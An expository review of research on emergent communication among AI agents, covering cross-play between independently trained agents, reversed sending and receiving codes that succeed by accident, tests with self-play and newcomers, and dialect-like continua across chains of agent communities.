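The tie between codes breaks when signals differ in effort and meanings differ in frequency. Suppose three meanings come up 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and three signals take 1, 2 and 3 units of effort to send. Giving the easier signals to the more common meanings takes an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.7 units per message. The other five codes average between 1.8 and 2.3. If the meanings were equally common, all six codes would average 2 units, and if the signals took equal effort, the codes would tie whatever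 the frequencies.

In *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations*, Bullard, Meier and colleagues (2020) tested agents on messages from strangers, using five meanings and ten signals. The most common meaning came up 44% of the time. Partners scored 0.97 whether or not signals carried a penalty. Strangers scored 0.15 without penalties and 0.58 with them, for relative scores of −0.55 and 0.26. Without penalties, strangers would have scored far higher by ignoring the messages and always naming the most common meaning. With penalties, a single code was best for everyone, but evidently not all five pairs found it.

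Most of that paper is about simulated bodies that signal by moving their joints and are penalized for the energy they use. Receivers could not interpret unfamiliar senders, so the researchers trained an additional receiver by letting it observe some of the senders, then tested it on the rest. With ten meanings, always guessing the most common one would have scored 0.34. The new receiver scored 0.30 when it saw the whole movement and 0.61 when it was given only the movement's energy. The senders' code was therefore partly readable, but the receiver could not identify energy as the relevant feature by itself.

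In *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication*, agents communicate five meanings using 17 signals. One signal has the lowest cost, and the other 16 form four groups of four, with equal costs within each group. With ordinary training, agents scored 0.95 with their partners and 0.24 with strangers. Quasi-equivalence discovery trains several pairs and looks for relabellings that turn one pair's code into another's, to find which signals are interchangeable. It then applies Other-Play to those signals and repeats the process until agents do as well with strangers as with partners. With this method, both scores were 0.93.

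The researchers also removed the two conditions, separately and both together. With equal costs, the method's stranger score fell to 0.27. With equal frequencies, it fell to 0.20, the 1/n that the derivation gives for five meanings. It was also 0.20 with neither condition. Both conditions are therefore necessary, at least in this small game. The method also depends on all agents facing the same costs and frequencies, which is plausible for robots with similar bodies but less so for software agents sending text.

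Cope and Schoots gave strangers a chance to agree on a code after meeting. At the start of each game, a teacher and a student see the same three items one after the other, and the teacher sends one of five symbols with each. Then only the teacher sees one of the items and sends a symbol, and the student has to name the item. Six agents with ordinary training relied on fixed codes instead of agreeing on one during the game. Each agent scored perfectly when it played both roles, but over 30 encounters between strangers they scored 0.39 ± 0.32, about what random codes would give.

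Shuffling the symbols for every game made fixed codes useless in training, so students had to learn from the lesson. Strangers trained this way scored 0.96. Randomly replacing the teacher's symbol 30% of the time worked about as well, with a score of 0.98, though from only six encounters. Replacing it every time lowered the score to 0.49, because the teachers never learned to give each item its own symbol. The students still can't predict which code a stranger will use, but they can learn to understand it from three examples, which in dialect terms makes their understanding acquired.

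### Cross-play in larger tasks

*Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning* reports cross-play results in two grid worlds. In one, four agents that can't see each other have to surround their prey. In the other, three agents look for a goal among obstacles. The paper's method trains agents to send similar messages when they are at about the same point in the same episode. Agents that train together this way end up with nearly the same code. Their messages about the same observations had a similarity of at least 0.92, where 1 is identical, compared with less than 0.7 for two of the three other methods.

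Strangers from separate runs of this method still did badly. In the search for the goal, they needed 469 steps on average out of a maximum of 512. Strangers from the other three methods, each paired within its own method, needed between 476 and 492. The paper describes pairings across methods as worse still, but in its table the fastest combination, at 440 steps, paired agents from two different methods. The test was probably too hard to rank the methods reliably, since almost all the averages were close to the limit. The hunting task separated the methods somewhat better. Strangers trained with the paper's method had an average reward of −17, and all other combinations did worse, from −23 to −38.

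In *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, Chauhan and Bera (2026) studied an aerial observer that guides a ground vehicle to a goal. The observer sees which of four sectors contains the goal and sends the vehicle one of four symbols at each step. They paired agents from 25 training runs with agents from every other run, which makes 600 ordered pairs. Agents trained together succeeded 98.0% of the time, and agents from different runs succeeded 14.4% of the time.

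With random one-to-one codes for four sectors, strangers would score 25%. But the symbols in these runs reflected the direction the vehicle had to steer about as much as they reflected the sector. The vehicle also needs a series of messages to reach the goal, so agreeing on one symbol is probably not enough.

If the codes differed only in their labels, a suitable relabelling would make them readable. Chauhan and Bera searched for the best relabelling for each pair, but it closed only 17% of the gap between partners and strangers. A scrambled relabelling, which should not have helped at all, closed 9%. They had expected a separate relabelling for each context to work better. After eight runs, the difference between the two approaches was +0.005, too uncertain to show which was better. After 25 runs it was −0.022, so the separate relabellings were slightly worse, probably because some contexts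 came up too rarely to fit them properly.

Sketches are a more hopeful case because they are not fully interchangeable. For each group size, Kim trained 16 separate groups and tested all 240 ordered pairs. On digits, pairs of 256-agent groups averaged 0.898, but the median was 0.974 because a few pairs did much worse. Larger groups produced sketches that looked more like drawings a program had optimised purely to resemble the image. Agents whose sketches were closer to these drawings were also easier for strangers to read (absolute correlations of 0.50 to 0.74). Training one sender with many receivers, or one receiver with many senders, helped much less than training everyone with everyone.

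Large groups do not by themselves make a code readable to strangers. A population can rename its arbitrary symbols together as easily as a pair can, so all n! codes remain possible. Hu, Lerer and colleagues had tried training a population for Hanabi, but it did not produce high scores between strangers. Group size seems to matter in Kim's experiment because resemblance offers a common solution, and agents with many partners have more reason to use it.

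Language models can devise incompatible signalling strategies even though they share many human conventions. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) asked several models to devise strategies separately for a game in which Alice has to tell Bob which lever is correct. DeepSeek V3.2 proposed sending "square" if the lever was the same as the last one and "circle" if it had changed. Gemini 3 Pro planned to use the first round for Bob to learn Alice's signals. These strategies and the one favoured by a third model, Grok 4.1 Fast, were all incompatible with each other. The models chose them by reasoning about the game, so the problem can arise without any reinforcement learning on it.

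Most of these experiments use strangers that differ only in their random seed. Agents from independent teams would also differ in many small programming details. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough* (2026) describes an experiment that imitated this by training agents with several implementations of Other-Play. Strangers from different implementations did about as well together as strangers from the same one. This supports the usual practice of varying only the seed, although the study covers one game, Yokai, and one underlying algorithm.

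Pairing agents that learned by different methods can lower or raise their scores. In the Hanabi experiments of Yu and colleagues, one method's agents scored 14.12 with each other and 11.32 with agents from two other methods, while another method's agents scored 7.70 with each other and 9.97 with outsiders. Reports of cross-play scores should therefore describe the strangers.

### Misunderstanding or lack of skill

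Strangers can fail at a task even when they understand each other's messages. A ground vehicle may miss the goal because it misreads its instructions or because it drives badly. In the hunting task, agents also have to adapt to how strangers move. Strangers can also succeed without understanding the messages, if the task can be done without communicating.

The simplest remedy is a task that involves only communication. Referential games come close, and the agents in Cope and Schoots can only send symbols and name items. The receiver still has to recognise the items, but its partner score shows whether it can.

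In more complex tasks, a tester can compare the strangers with agents that exchange no messages. Chauhan and Bera had two simulated humanoids carry an object by fixed handles, and they succeeded 99.9% of the time in silence because each could feel what the other was doing. Strangers could therefore get a nearly perfect score on this task without understanding any symbols. In another task, two arms handled an object together, but only one of them knew the target. Partners with a learned code succeeded 56% of the time and silent agents 49%, a difference that could be due to chance. Even the partners' score may therefore not be evidence that their code works.

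This comparison is fair only if the silent agents are reasonably competent. In the driving task, agents that learned without messages never reached the goal, because they had learned to collect partial rewards instead. Chauhan and Bera therefore hand-wrote a controller that used no messages, and it succeeded 24.2% of the time. With this as the chance level, the strangers' 14.4% success rate becomes a relative score of −0.13. The messages apparently sent vehicles to the wrong places. The cross-play tables in *Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning* include no silent agents, so they don't show how much of the strangers' failure was due to their codes.

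Testing agents with a code that the researcher knows also helps. Chauhan and Bera replaced the learned sender with a scripted one that had the same four symbols, and trained a receiver to follow it. The vehicle reached the goal 99.9% of the time, so a receiver that understood its messages could easily do the task. Cope and Schoots used artificial partners to test each role separately. They gave students a teacher that used a random code, and gave teachers a random code to follow. After training with shuffled symbols, students got the maximum score for adapting to the code and teachers got zero. The success with strangers therefore came from the students adapting, and the teachers could keep using the same code with everyone.

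A more direct method would be to leave the receiver with its usual partner and replace only the partner's message with the one a stranger would have sent in the same situation. The partner would otherwise act as usual, so any drop in the score would come from the unfamiliar message.

These controls help explain why strangers fail, but they don't show that agents who succeed together attach the same meanings to their signals. According to *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025), most studies don't check this.

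## When partners succeed without sharing meanings

Two agents can succeed every time even if each of them uses every signal one way when sending and the opposite way when receiving. Suppose the state is red or green, and the receiver can open or close a switch. Opening is right for red and closing is right for green. Agents X and Y take turns at sending and have two signals, 0 and 1. X sends 0 for red and 1 for green, and Y has learned to respond correctly. Y sends 1 for red and 0 for green, and X has learned to respond to that. There are four possible episodes:

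| Sender | State | Signal | Receiver's act | Right? | What the sender would do on receiving that signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | red | 0 | Y opens | yes | close |
| X | green | 1 | Y closes | yes | open |
| Y | red | 1 | X opens | yes | close |
| Y | green | 0 | X closes | yes | open |

The partner score is perfect in both directions, so training has no errors left to correct. But if X received its own message about red, it would close the switch.

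Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues studied this situation in *Successful Misunderstandings*. They count an episode as meeting the sender's intent if the sender, given the same signal, would have acted as the receiver did. A successful misunderstanding is an episode that earns a positive reward without meeting the sender's intent. All four episodes in the table are successful misunderstandings.

### Two agents in separate environments

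The experiments used a Lewis game in which the agents are in separate environments, so the sender never sees the receiver's act. Both agents receive the same reward, +1 or −1, and neither knows in advance which act suits which state. Kondylidis and colleagues used separate environments to represent partners that perceive the world very differently, such as people and machines, though no people took part.

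Each agent keeps one set of running totals for sending, which records how much reward each signal has earned for each state, and another for receiving, which records how much each act has earned for each signal. The higher a choice's total, the more likely the agent is to make it. A sender considers only signals that have earned more for the current state than for the other one, and coins a new signal if there are none. Agents forget signals they haven't used in their last 20 episodes. They make 20% of their choices at random at first, and this share falls to zero over the first 5,000 episodes. Nothing connects the two sets of totals, so an agent can learn one code for sending and the reverse for receiving.

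The team ran the experiment 1,000 times, for 10,000 episodes each. By the end, pairs had a mean reward of 1.00, but only 49% of episodes met the sender's intent. This is about what would be expected by chance, because each direction has two possible codes. The pair settles on a code for each direction separately, so the directions match in half the runs.

The average of 49% therefore combines pairs that nearly always met the sender's intent with pairs that almost never did. The paper reports that each group made up 40% of runs. However, nearly every run must have been at one extreme or the other, because the standard deviation was 0.49 and the maximum for a score between 0 and 1 is 0.50. Full agreement between the two directions would be much rarer in larger games, which allow many more codes.

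A successful misunderstanding can also teach an agent something false about the task. X sends 0 for red and earns a reward. If X assumes that Y reads signals as X does, it will conclude that Y closed the switch and that closing is therefore right for red. If X then had to see the state and work the switch itself, it would be wrong every time.

### When a third agent joins

Kondylidis and colleagues then added an untrained third agent to each pair and continued for another 10,000 episodes. The mean reward recovered only to 0.80. Because a success scored 1 and a failure scored −1, this means 90% of episodes succeeded. Pairs that shared a code adapted to the newcomer, but pairs with reversed codes did not.

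The learning rule helps explain why. X uses 0 for red and Y uses 0 for green. The newcomer, Z, cannot tell which of them sent a message, so it reads their signals correctly only half the time. The rule gives X little incentive to change. X's total for sending 0 for red is above 2,000 by then, and even if it loses a point every time it sends 0 to Z, it gains one every time it sends 0 to Y.

When Z sends, it can avoid the problem by inventing new signals that X and Y can learn, so it fails only when it receives. Z receives in a third of all episodes and gets half of those wrong, so five episodes in six succeed, for a mean reward of 0.67. The other half of runs recover fully, which brings the overall mean to 0.83, close to the reported 0.80. The failure to recover therefore depends on the learners as well as on the code. Agents that gave more weight to recent episodes, or started experimenting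 again when an unfamiliar agent arrived, might do better.

Two further experiments started with groups of three agents. In one, all three interacted with each other, and a fourth agent joined later. In the other, two of the three could not interact until the second half.

| First 10,000 episodes | Mean reward | Intent met | Alignment | Change | Mean reward 10,000 episodes later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
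| Two agents | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.48 | A third agent joins | 0.80 |
| Three agents, all interacting | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 | A fourth agent joins | 0.99 |
| Three agents, two kept apart | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.68 | The two start interacting | 0.71 |

Alignment measures how similarly the agents use signals. When all three agents interacted, they learned more slowly at first than pairs did. Their mean reward after 100 episodes was 0.36, compared with 0.60 for pairs, but they nearly always ended up with one code.

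If three agents, X, Y and Z, have to understand one another using the same two signals and can't tell who is sending, each can read only one code. X and Z have to send in the same way for Y to understand both, and Y and Z have to do the same for X. All three therefore send alike, and since each can read the others, each can also read its own messages. *Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games* (2019) and *From Grunts to Grammar* (Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues, 2025) report the same contrast between two and three agents in deep networks.

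The argument fails if X and Z never interact. Y still forces them to send the same code, but Y can send the reverse code, which both of them learn to read. An alignment of 0.68 is then about what chance gives, because X and Z always agree and each agrees with Y in half the runs, for an average of (1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3 = 0.67.

In the runs with reversed codes, X and Z fail completely when they finally meet. X sends 0 for red, and Z, which has learned from Y that 0 stands for green, closes the switch. They fail even though they match each other in how they send every signal and in how they interpret it. Their failures make up a third of all episodes, which reduces the mean reward in those runs to 0.33 and the overall average to about 0.67. The reported average was 0.69 after 100 episodes and only 0.71 after 10,000. Groups of four, in which two pairs could at first interact only with each other's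 members, ended at 0.68.

Reversed codes can thus persist whenever agents form two camps and communicate only with members of the opposite camp. A ring of ten agents has this structure because neighbours belong to opposite camps. Dubova, Moskvichev and Goldstone (2020), in *Reinforcement Communication Learning in Different Social Network Structures*, found that agents in such a ring earned more reward than agents in other networks, although the same agent used different vocabularies in its two roles. But the game also penalised agents for repeating an act too often, and the researchers suspect that the ring mainly did well on that part, so its reward may be a poor measure of communication. Agents in random networks, with about two partners each on average, developed nearly symmetric codes, so agents don't seem to need to meet every other agent to develop such codes.

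### Testing an agent on its own messages

The simplest way to detect reversed codes is to test self-comprehension by pairing an agent with a copy of itself. In the example, X would fail every time, while guessing would succeed half the time. The test needs no further training or other agents.

Lian, Verhoef and Bisazza (2024), in *NeLLCom-X*, found a reversal of this kind in word order. Their agents learn a small artificial language from examples, then adapt it through reward. In a sentence such as "Tom Jerry chase", either the chaser or the one being chased can come first, and an optional marker shows which is which. The researchers paired agents that usually put the subject first with agents that usually put the object first. Neither group used the marker much. The partners came to understand each other but hardly understood their own messages. Many had settled on opposite orders without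 markers, so one agent could say "Tom Jerry chase" to mean that Tom chases Jerry, and take the same words from its partner to mean that Jerry chases Tom.

This happened even though each agent's sending and receiving networks shared their representations of words. Lian and colleagues prevented it by having agents practise on their own messages after every ten turns with a partner. Self-practice has the same effect as a third partner, because an agent that has to understand both its partner's messages and its own needs the two of them to use the same code. But agents trained this way have practised understanding themselves, so a high self-comprehension score is weaker evidence that they will understand other agents.

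Like a stranger's score, a self-comprehension score has to be compared with what agents can do without messages. In *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit* (2019), one agent sees a fruit and the other sees two tools, and they exchange messages until one of them picks a tool for the fruit. Partners chose the better tool about 97% of the time, and agents playing with copies of themselves did so 67% of the time. Guessing gives about 50%, but agents that learned to play without messages scored about 85% or more, because some tools are better than others for most fruits. The 67% therefore doesn't show that agents partly understood their own messages.

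To check whether the two agents' codes overlapped, the researchers trained classifiers to identify the fruit and tools from the messages. When the agents swapped roles, the classifiers did no better than guesses based on how common each item was. Evidently, the agents had scored 67% because of what they had learned about tools, and their codes had little or nothing in common.

### Testing with a newcomer

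Another test is to add a new agent and measure how well and how quickly it learns the code. This can reveal a problem that self-comprehension tests miss. Suppose agent X sends signals 0 and 1, agent Y sends 2 and 3, and both can read all four. They score perfectly as partners and understand their own signals, but a newcomer has to learn two codes.

Larger groups do develop such differences. Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, trained groups of ten agents that switched roles and could all meet each other. The sender chose from 100 symbols to distinguish an object in an image from one distractor. The agents succeeded 99% of the time, but two senders shown the same scene chose the same symbol only 54% of the time. When receivers also learned to imitate the senders' choices, agreement rose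 to 94%.

The team then tested how disagreement affects a newcomer's learning. They trained groups of 100 agents on a colour game, with varying amounts of imitation, until each group succeeded 95% of the time, and then added a new receiver. The receiver needed about 10,000 interactions on average to reach 95% in groups that had not imitated, and fewer than 5,000 in groups that had imitated most. Agreement may not be the only reason for the faster learning, because imitation also reduces the number of symbols in use, which makes a code quicker to learn. The newcomers could learn even the less uniform codes, presumably because the senders mostly used different symbols for the same thing. Reversed codes are worse because one symbol has opposite meanings, and more practice doesn't resolve the conflict.

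*GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) tested newcomers using language models. An observer reports the symptoms of an imaginary alien, and a specialist replies with a treatment. Each character takes time, so pairs often invent very short codes. After 14 rounds, the researchers replaced the observer with one that had seen up to ten rounds of messages and actions, but not the discussions in which the original pair had agreed on its code.

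One pair of Claude Opus 4.7 agents succeeded in 93.9% of rounds without a replacement, but in only 54.5% with a new observer. For one pair of GPT-5.4 agents, success rose from 84.8% to 97.0% with a new observer. These are selected examples, and each percentage apparently covers 33 rounds, so the rise represents only four more successful rounds. Of the paper's four examples, the Opus pair had the highest success before the observer was replaced and the largest drop afterward, so its score with the original partner did not predict the drop.

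A newcomer may fail because the original agents use their signals in conflicting ways, or because it has seen too few examples. In Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' experiment, newcomers did better on average when they had seen more rounds. Also testing whether each original agent understands its own signals would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Are three agents enough?

Kondylidis and colleagues conclude that shared meanings are assured only if there are at least three agents and every agent can interact with every other. They also propose using three such agents to test others, reasoning that any agent that succeeds with one of the three can be assumed to share their code. This inference is sound if the new agent succeeds in every state and in both roles, and uses the same signals as the three. An agent that only sends might use its own signals, which its partner has learned separately.

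The evidence for this conclusion comes from tiny games. The team repeated the experiments with three states and three acts, and with unequal rewards, and reports the same pattern but gives no figures. Their agents also forget unused signals quickly, which probably helped groups of three reduce their signals to an average of 2.12 each. Toquebiau and colleagues' ten agents had many more symbols available, and without imitation they did not converge on one code even though they could all meet.

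The problem doesn't seem to depend on separate environments. Toquebiau and colleagues also trained groups in which half the agents only sent and the other half only received. Sender and receiver saw the same scene, and receivers learned the right answer after each failure. These groups succeeded 98% of the time, but two senders chose the same symbol in less than 2% of cases. Separate environments do rule out one remedy, because a receiver that never finds out the state cannot imitate how the sender responds to it.

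The argument for three agents also assumes that receivers don't know who is sending. That was true in these experiments, and Lian and colleagues list it as a limitation of their own work. If messages identified the sender, a receiver could learn a separate code for each partner, and a group of any size could work together perfectly without sharing a code.

Larger studies would therefore have to show that three agents still converge when there are dozens of meanings, plenty of spare signals and a name on every message. They would need to report self-comprehension and the newcomer's progress for each run, since an average can hide opposite outcomes. The original agents should also still be able to change when the newcomer arrives, because otherwise a failure may only reflect their inability to adapt. To cover mixed groups of people and machines, which motivated the original study, the studies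 would need to include human participants.

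## Graded intelligibility along a chain of agent communities

Three agents that all meet one another usually settle on one code. In a large population, though, each agent may interact only with its neighbours. Human dialects often developed under similar conditions, and in many places there is no clear point where one language ends and the next begins.

A dialect continuum is a chain of language varieties in which speakers of neighbouring varieties understand each other but speakers from the two ends do not. In the early nineteenth century, one stretched from the far south of the German-speaking area to the far west of the Dutch-speaking area. Another runs from the Iberian peninsula through France to southern Italy, and there are others in the Arabic, Turkic and Chinese language areas. Dialects differ in many words and sounds, and each difference has its own boundary on the map. These boundaries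 rarely coincide exactly, so someone travelling along the continuum meets the differences a few at a time.

### How many languages does a chain contain?

Many linguists treat two varieties as dialects of one language if their speakers understand each other. This rule can give contradictory results in a dialect continuum. Suppose speakers of A and B understand each other, and so do speakers of B and C, but speakers of A and C do not. Under the rule, the three varieties can't be one language, because speakers of A and C don't understand each other, or three languages, because speakers of A and B do.

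Hammarström (2008), in *Counting Languages in Dialect Continua Using the Criterion of Mutual Intelligibility*, showed that the chain can still have a definite number of languages. This is the smallest number of groups the chain can be divided into so that everyone within a group understands everyone else in it. For A, B and C, the number is two, but B could go with A or with C, so the count doesn't determine where the boundary lies. In a chain of five varieties where only neighbours understand each other, the count is three, and the boundaries can be drawn in three ways: AB, CD and E; AB, C and DE; or A, BC and DE.

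*Taking taxonomy seriously in Linguistics* (Tamburelli, 2021) treats intelligibility as the criterion for distinguishing languages from dialects. In 2014, Tamburelli suggested that in a chain of varieties A, B and C, B belongs with the neighbour to which it is closer, either in measured linguistic distance or in tested intelligibility. If A and B score 90% with each other and B and C score 80%, A and B are one language and C is another. This rule usually gives a single answer, but a difference of a few percentage points can decide it, and an easier story or a clearer speaker could shift a score by that much.

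Both methods also need a threshold for what counts as understanding. In the 2014 study, Tamburelli took 75% as the minimum for unimpaired communication and found that Tuscans scored 44.3% on Milanese. A different test might have changed this result. The Danish pupils in Doetjes's study would pass a 75% threshold on true/false questions but fail it on short summaries of the same Swedish text. Hudson (1996) preferred to avoid the question because any answer would be arbitrary. In practice, people often distinguish languages on political grounds. Danish, Norwegian and Swedish count as three languages because each has its own state and written standard, although their speakers can follow each other with some effort.

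There is some evidence for a natural threshold. Wichmann's *How to distinguish languages and dialects* (2019) compared vocabulary from more than 7,000 varieties and found that the distances between them tend to form two clusters, one for close pairs and one for distant pairs. The dividing point was similar across datasets. However, the study measured differences in vocabulary, not comprehension. Even an agreed threshold would leave the problem of A, B and C, because the distances from A to B and from B to C can both fall below it while the distance from A to C exceeds it.

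### A game with half an image each

In *Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, Graesser, Cho and Kiela produced a linguistic continuum among communities of neural networks. To their knowledge, it was the first study of contact between such communities.

Their game uses pictures of a single coloured shape, such as a green triangle. The program splits each picture at random and shows one part to each agent. Both agents see the same ten captions, such as "there is a green triangle", and have to pick the one that fits the whole picture. In 82 to 84% of pictures, only one agent can see the shape, so it has to inform the other. Each agent first guesses without information from its partner. One agent then sends a message of eight binary digits, which allows 256 messages, and the other replies with eight digits. Both guess again, and the pair succeeds only if both final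 answers are right.

The researchers tried several rewards, and the most successful one was based on improvement. Each agent's improvement is 1 if it went from wrong to right during the exchange, 0 if nothing changed, and −1 if it went from right to wrong. Both agents receive the sum of their two improvements. If one agent saw the triangle and was right throughout, and the other went from wrong to right, each gets 0 + 1 = 1. A pair therefore gets no reward for pictures that both agents could identify alone.

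The agents used reward only to learn what to send. They learned to choose captions by being told the right answer. All agents started with a ready-made image recogniser and ready-made representations of English words, so they had much in common before training, but none of it linked a particular message to a particular meaning.

The study gives chance as 10%, the success rate of one agent picking a caption at random, but a pair that exchanged no messages could score up to about 25% (0.17 + 0.83 × 0.1). In about 17% of pictures the shape lies partly in both halves, so both agents may recognise it. In the other 83%, the agent that sees nothing still guesses right one time in ten. A pair that scores only 10% is therefore probably being misled by its messages. Even a pair that understood each other perfectly would sometimes fail, because in 13 to 16% of examples more than one caption may fit.

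The first experiment compared how well agents communicated with their partners (the partner score) and with copies of themselves (self-comprehension). Two agents trained together succeeded often with each other, but each scored only 10% with a copy of itself. In communities of three, four, five, eight and ten agents, where all agents played with each other, self-comprehension was indistinguishable from the partner score. Regardless of size, communities took 150,000 to 200,000 plays per agent to reach an average success rate of 75%.

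### Two communities in contact

Graesser and colleagues then trained two communities of ten agents separately, linked some agents from one community to agents in the other, and let all the agents continue learning. They varied the share of cross-community pairs that were linked. In the results below, agents played twice as many games with the other community as within their own, and the scores are averages over all cross-community pairs after 200,000 plays.

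| Share of cross-community pairs linked | Success between communities |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 42.1% |
| 0.15 | 51.1% |
| 0.20 | 65.6% |
| 0.50 | 66.7% |
| 0.75 | 66.3% |

Beyond a share of about 0.2, further links made almost no difference. Success also depended on how often the communities played each other. With a share of 0.2 but half as many games between communities as within them, success was 52.4%. All these scores were measured at a fixed point in training, so they partly reflect how fast understanding spread, and the sparsely linked communities might have caught up later.

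The researchers also report that agents with no links to the other community soon learned to communicate with it. They conclude that a shared code can spread to agents that never had direct contact with outsiders. This is plausible, but few agents can have been in that position. With ten possible partners in the other community and a link probability of 0.2, an agent has no links with probability 0.8 to the power of ten, or 0.11, which is about one agent in each community of ten. A link probability of 0.1 would leave three or four such agents per community, which would be a better test.

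To find out where the final code came from, the researchers kept copies of the agents from before contact and had them play with the agents from the end of training, which tested comprehension between a code and its ancestor. One community always had ten agents, and the other had between three and ten. When the sizes were clearly unequal, the majority's archived agents understood the final code almost perfectly, while the minority's did little better than chance, so the minority had given up its code.

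The set-up favours this outcome. Half of all games in this experiment paired an agent from one community with an agent from the other. Because one community had ten agents and the other had three, each minority agent played many more of these games on average than each majority agent. If all links within communities carry equally many games, an agent in the minority plays about 89% of its games with the majority, while an agent in the majority plays only about 35% of its games with the minority. Small groups of people often face similar pressure, but an experiment that held each agent's share of outside contact constant would show whether community size matters in itself.

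When the two communities were equal or nearly equal in size, both sets of archived agents understood the final code about equally well, and clearly better than chance. Graesser and colleagues interpret the final code as a mixture of the two original codes, and compare it to a creole, a language that forms when speakers of different languages come into contact. However, these scores are averages over five runs, and they would look much the same if the agents had adopted the first community's code in some runs and the second's in others. Scores for each run would show whether this happened.

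The mixed codes were also simpler, in the sense that senders were more predictable. Entropy here measures how uncertain it is which message an agent will send in a given situation. It fell after contact in every case tested, and fell further when the communities were of similar size (ten and ten, or ten and nine) than when they were not (ten and four, or ten and three). Entropy does not measure a code's structure, which is usually what is meant when creoles are said, as they often are, to be simpler than their parent languages. Longer training alone may also make agents more predictable, so a useful control would be a community that trained for the same time without contact.

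Contact between communities does not always restore their earlier success. Kosela (2025), in *Emergent Communication in Merging Artificial Agent Populations*, used simpler agents that store categories and words and have no neural networks. Two populations of 100 agents first developed separate vocabularies, and then 20 agents from each began to interact across the border. Overall success fell from 0.32 to 0.30 and never recovered, although 200 agents that had learned together from the start did worse, at 0.25. Only about 16% of games after the merger crossed the border, and all of those were between border agents, so the overall score is a poor measure of how well ordinary members of the two populations would have understood each other.

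### Five communities in a row

To form the continuum, Graesser and colleagues first trained five communities of five agents separately. They then linked the communities in a chain from C1 to C5, so that each had contact only with its immediate neighbours, and continued training them all together.

Agents from neighbouring communities came to understand each other almost as well as members of the same community did. Success fell quickly with distance along the chain, and C1 and C5 scored close to chance with each other. When the middle community had ten agents instead of five, C2, C3 and C4 understood each other better, but communities at opposite ends of the chain understood each other less. The codes of C2 and C4 apparently shifted towards the middle code and away from those at the ends, just as the minority's code had shifted towards the majority's in the experiments with two communities.

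The researchers also linked every community directly to every other. All five then understood each other about equally well, whether or not the middle one was larger. Because the communities and the game were the same, this control is good evidence that the pattern of contact created the gradient.

### How far the comparison with dialects holds

The study defines mutual intelligibility as an agent's ability to play the game with itself, whereas dialect researchers use the term for understanding between two varieties. Before contact, both communities of ten would have passed the study's test, even though they had developed separate codes. Kim uses the term more as dialect researchers do, for whether signals have matching meanings across groups that learned them independently. The chain experiment tests agents from different communities on each other, so its results don't depend on the study's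 unusual definition.

Its scores don't show how well each community understands the other, though. A pair succeeds only if both agents are right, so a low score between C1 and C3 could mean that neither community understands the other or that only one of them fails to. In most pictures only one agent sees the shape, so a tester could distinguish these cases by sorting the games by which agent saw it.

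The scores also reflect practice as well as similarity between the codes. Some agents in C1 have practised with agents in C2, but none has ever met an agent from C3, so any success with C3 must come from similarity alone. The drop in scores from one step to two may therefore partly reflect the loss of practice. Testing only pairs of agents from neighbouring communities that had no link to each other would remove most of this difference in practice.

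Human continua also usually have a different history. Neighbouring dialects often descend from a common ancestor and have drifted apart, while these five codes began unrelated and became more alike through contact. The resulting pattern is similar, but the experiment shows only that contact can create a continuum, not whether drift would.

The evidence is also thin. The chain results are averages over three runs, and the contact results are averages over at most five. All of them come from one game with simple shapes, which Graesser and colleagues describe as a very simple vision task.

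### Later work on dialects in agent networks

Nobody appears to have repeated the chain of five communities, but several groups have studied related networks. Kim and Oh, in *Emergent Communication under Varying Group Sizes and Connectivities* (2021), found something like a continuum in a population that was not divided into communities. They placed a row of 64 agents that could see only colours opposite a row of 64 that could see only shapes. Agents communicated only with those nearby in the opposite row, and had to pick out an object, such as a blue circle, from ten. They succeeded 23.6% of the time without messages and up to 97.2% of the time with them.

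When agents could communicate only with those one place to either side, small clusters formed, and distant clusters sometimes happened to use similar messages. With a reach of 16 places, similarity followed distance more closely, and pairs that had never communicated in training also did better. During training, the receiver's errors directly adjusted the sender's network, so the result may not fully carry over to agents that learn only from reward.

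Kim and Oh also looked for networks with few links in which all agents could understand each other. In two groups of 16 agents, each agent could send to only three others. Success averaged over all pairs was 0.454 when those three were neighbours, 0.578 when they were chosen at random, and 0.894 in the best network found by a computer search. Linking everyone gave 0.950. On a scale where success without communication is 0 and success with full linking is 1, neighbour-only links scored 0.31 and the best network 0.92. In the best network, one agent in each group received messages from more than 12 others.

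When the search penalised long links instead of limiting their number, it produced a network of mostly short links and a few long ones. This network had 46 links and scored 0.877, while a network of 74 links between neighbours scored 0.454. A few well-placed long links can evidently prevent most of the loss of understanding over distance. Dubova and colleagues similarly found that adding more long-range links to rings of ten agents made the agents' use of signals more alike, but they did not measure whether distant agents understood each other.

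Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues tested rings in a more demanding task. Two agents move around a small grid that holds two items. Each agent learns the value of only one item, and both have to pick up the more valuable one at the same time. Agents closer together in the training network developed more similar codes. This suggests that a gradient can also form when agents learn only from reward and have to learn how to act as well as what to send. But a ring has no ends, so even the most distant agents are connected by two routes.

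If contact makes two communities converge, a chain might eventually converge too, and the continuum would then be only a stage in training. *Emergence of linguistic conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2018) gives some reason to doubt this. In its simpler version, agents only have to agree on a word for one object. When every agent could meet every other, the population settled on a single word. On grids and in sparse networks, agents agreed only with those nearby, and the population remained stuck in that state. It is unclear whether chains of neural networks also get stuck.

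High scores between neighbours also don't prove that their codes are similar. When Toquebiau and colleagues divided groups into senders and receivers, senders rarely chose the same symbol as each other, but communication succeeded because receivers had learned each sender's habits. Neighbours in a chain could likewise understand each other because they have learned two codes. Agents in the middle would then be bilingual, and their own code need not lie between those on either side.

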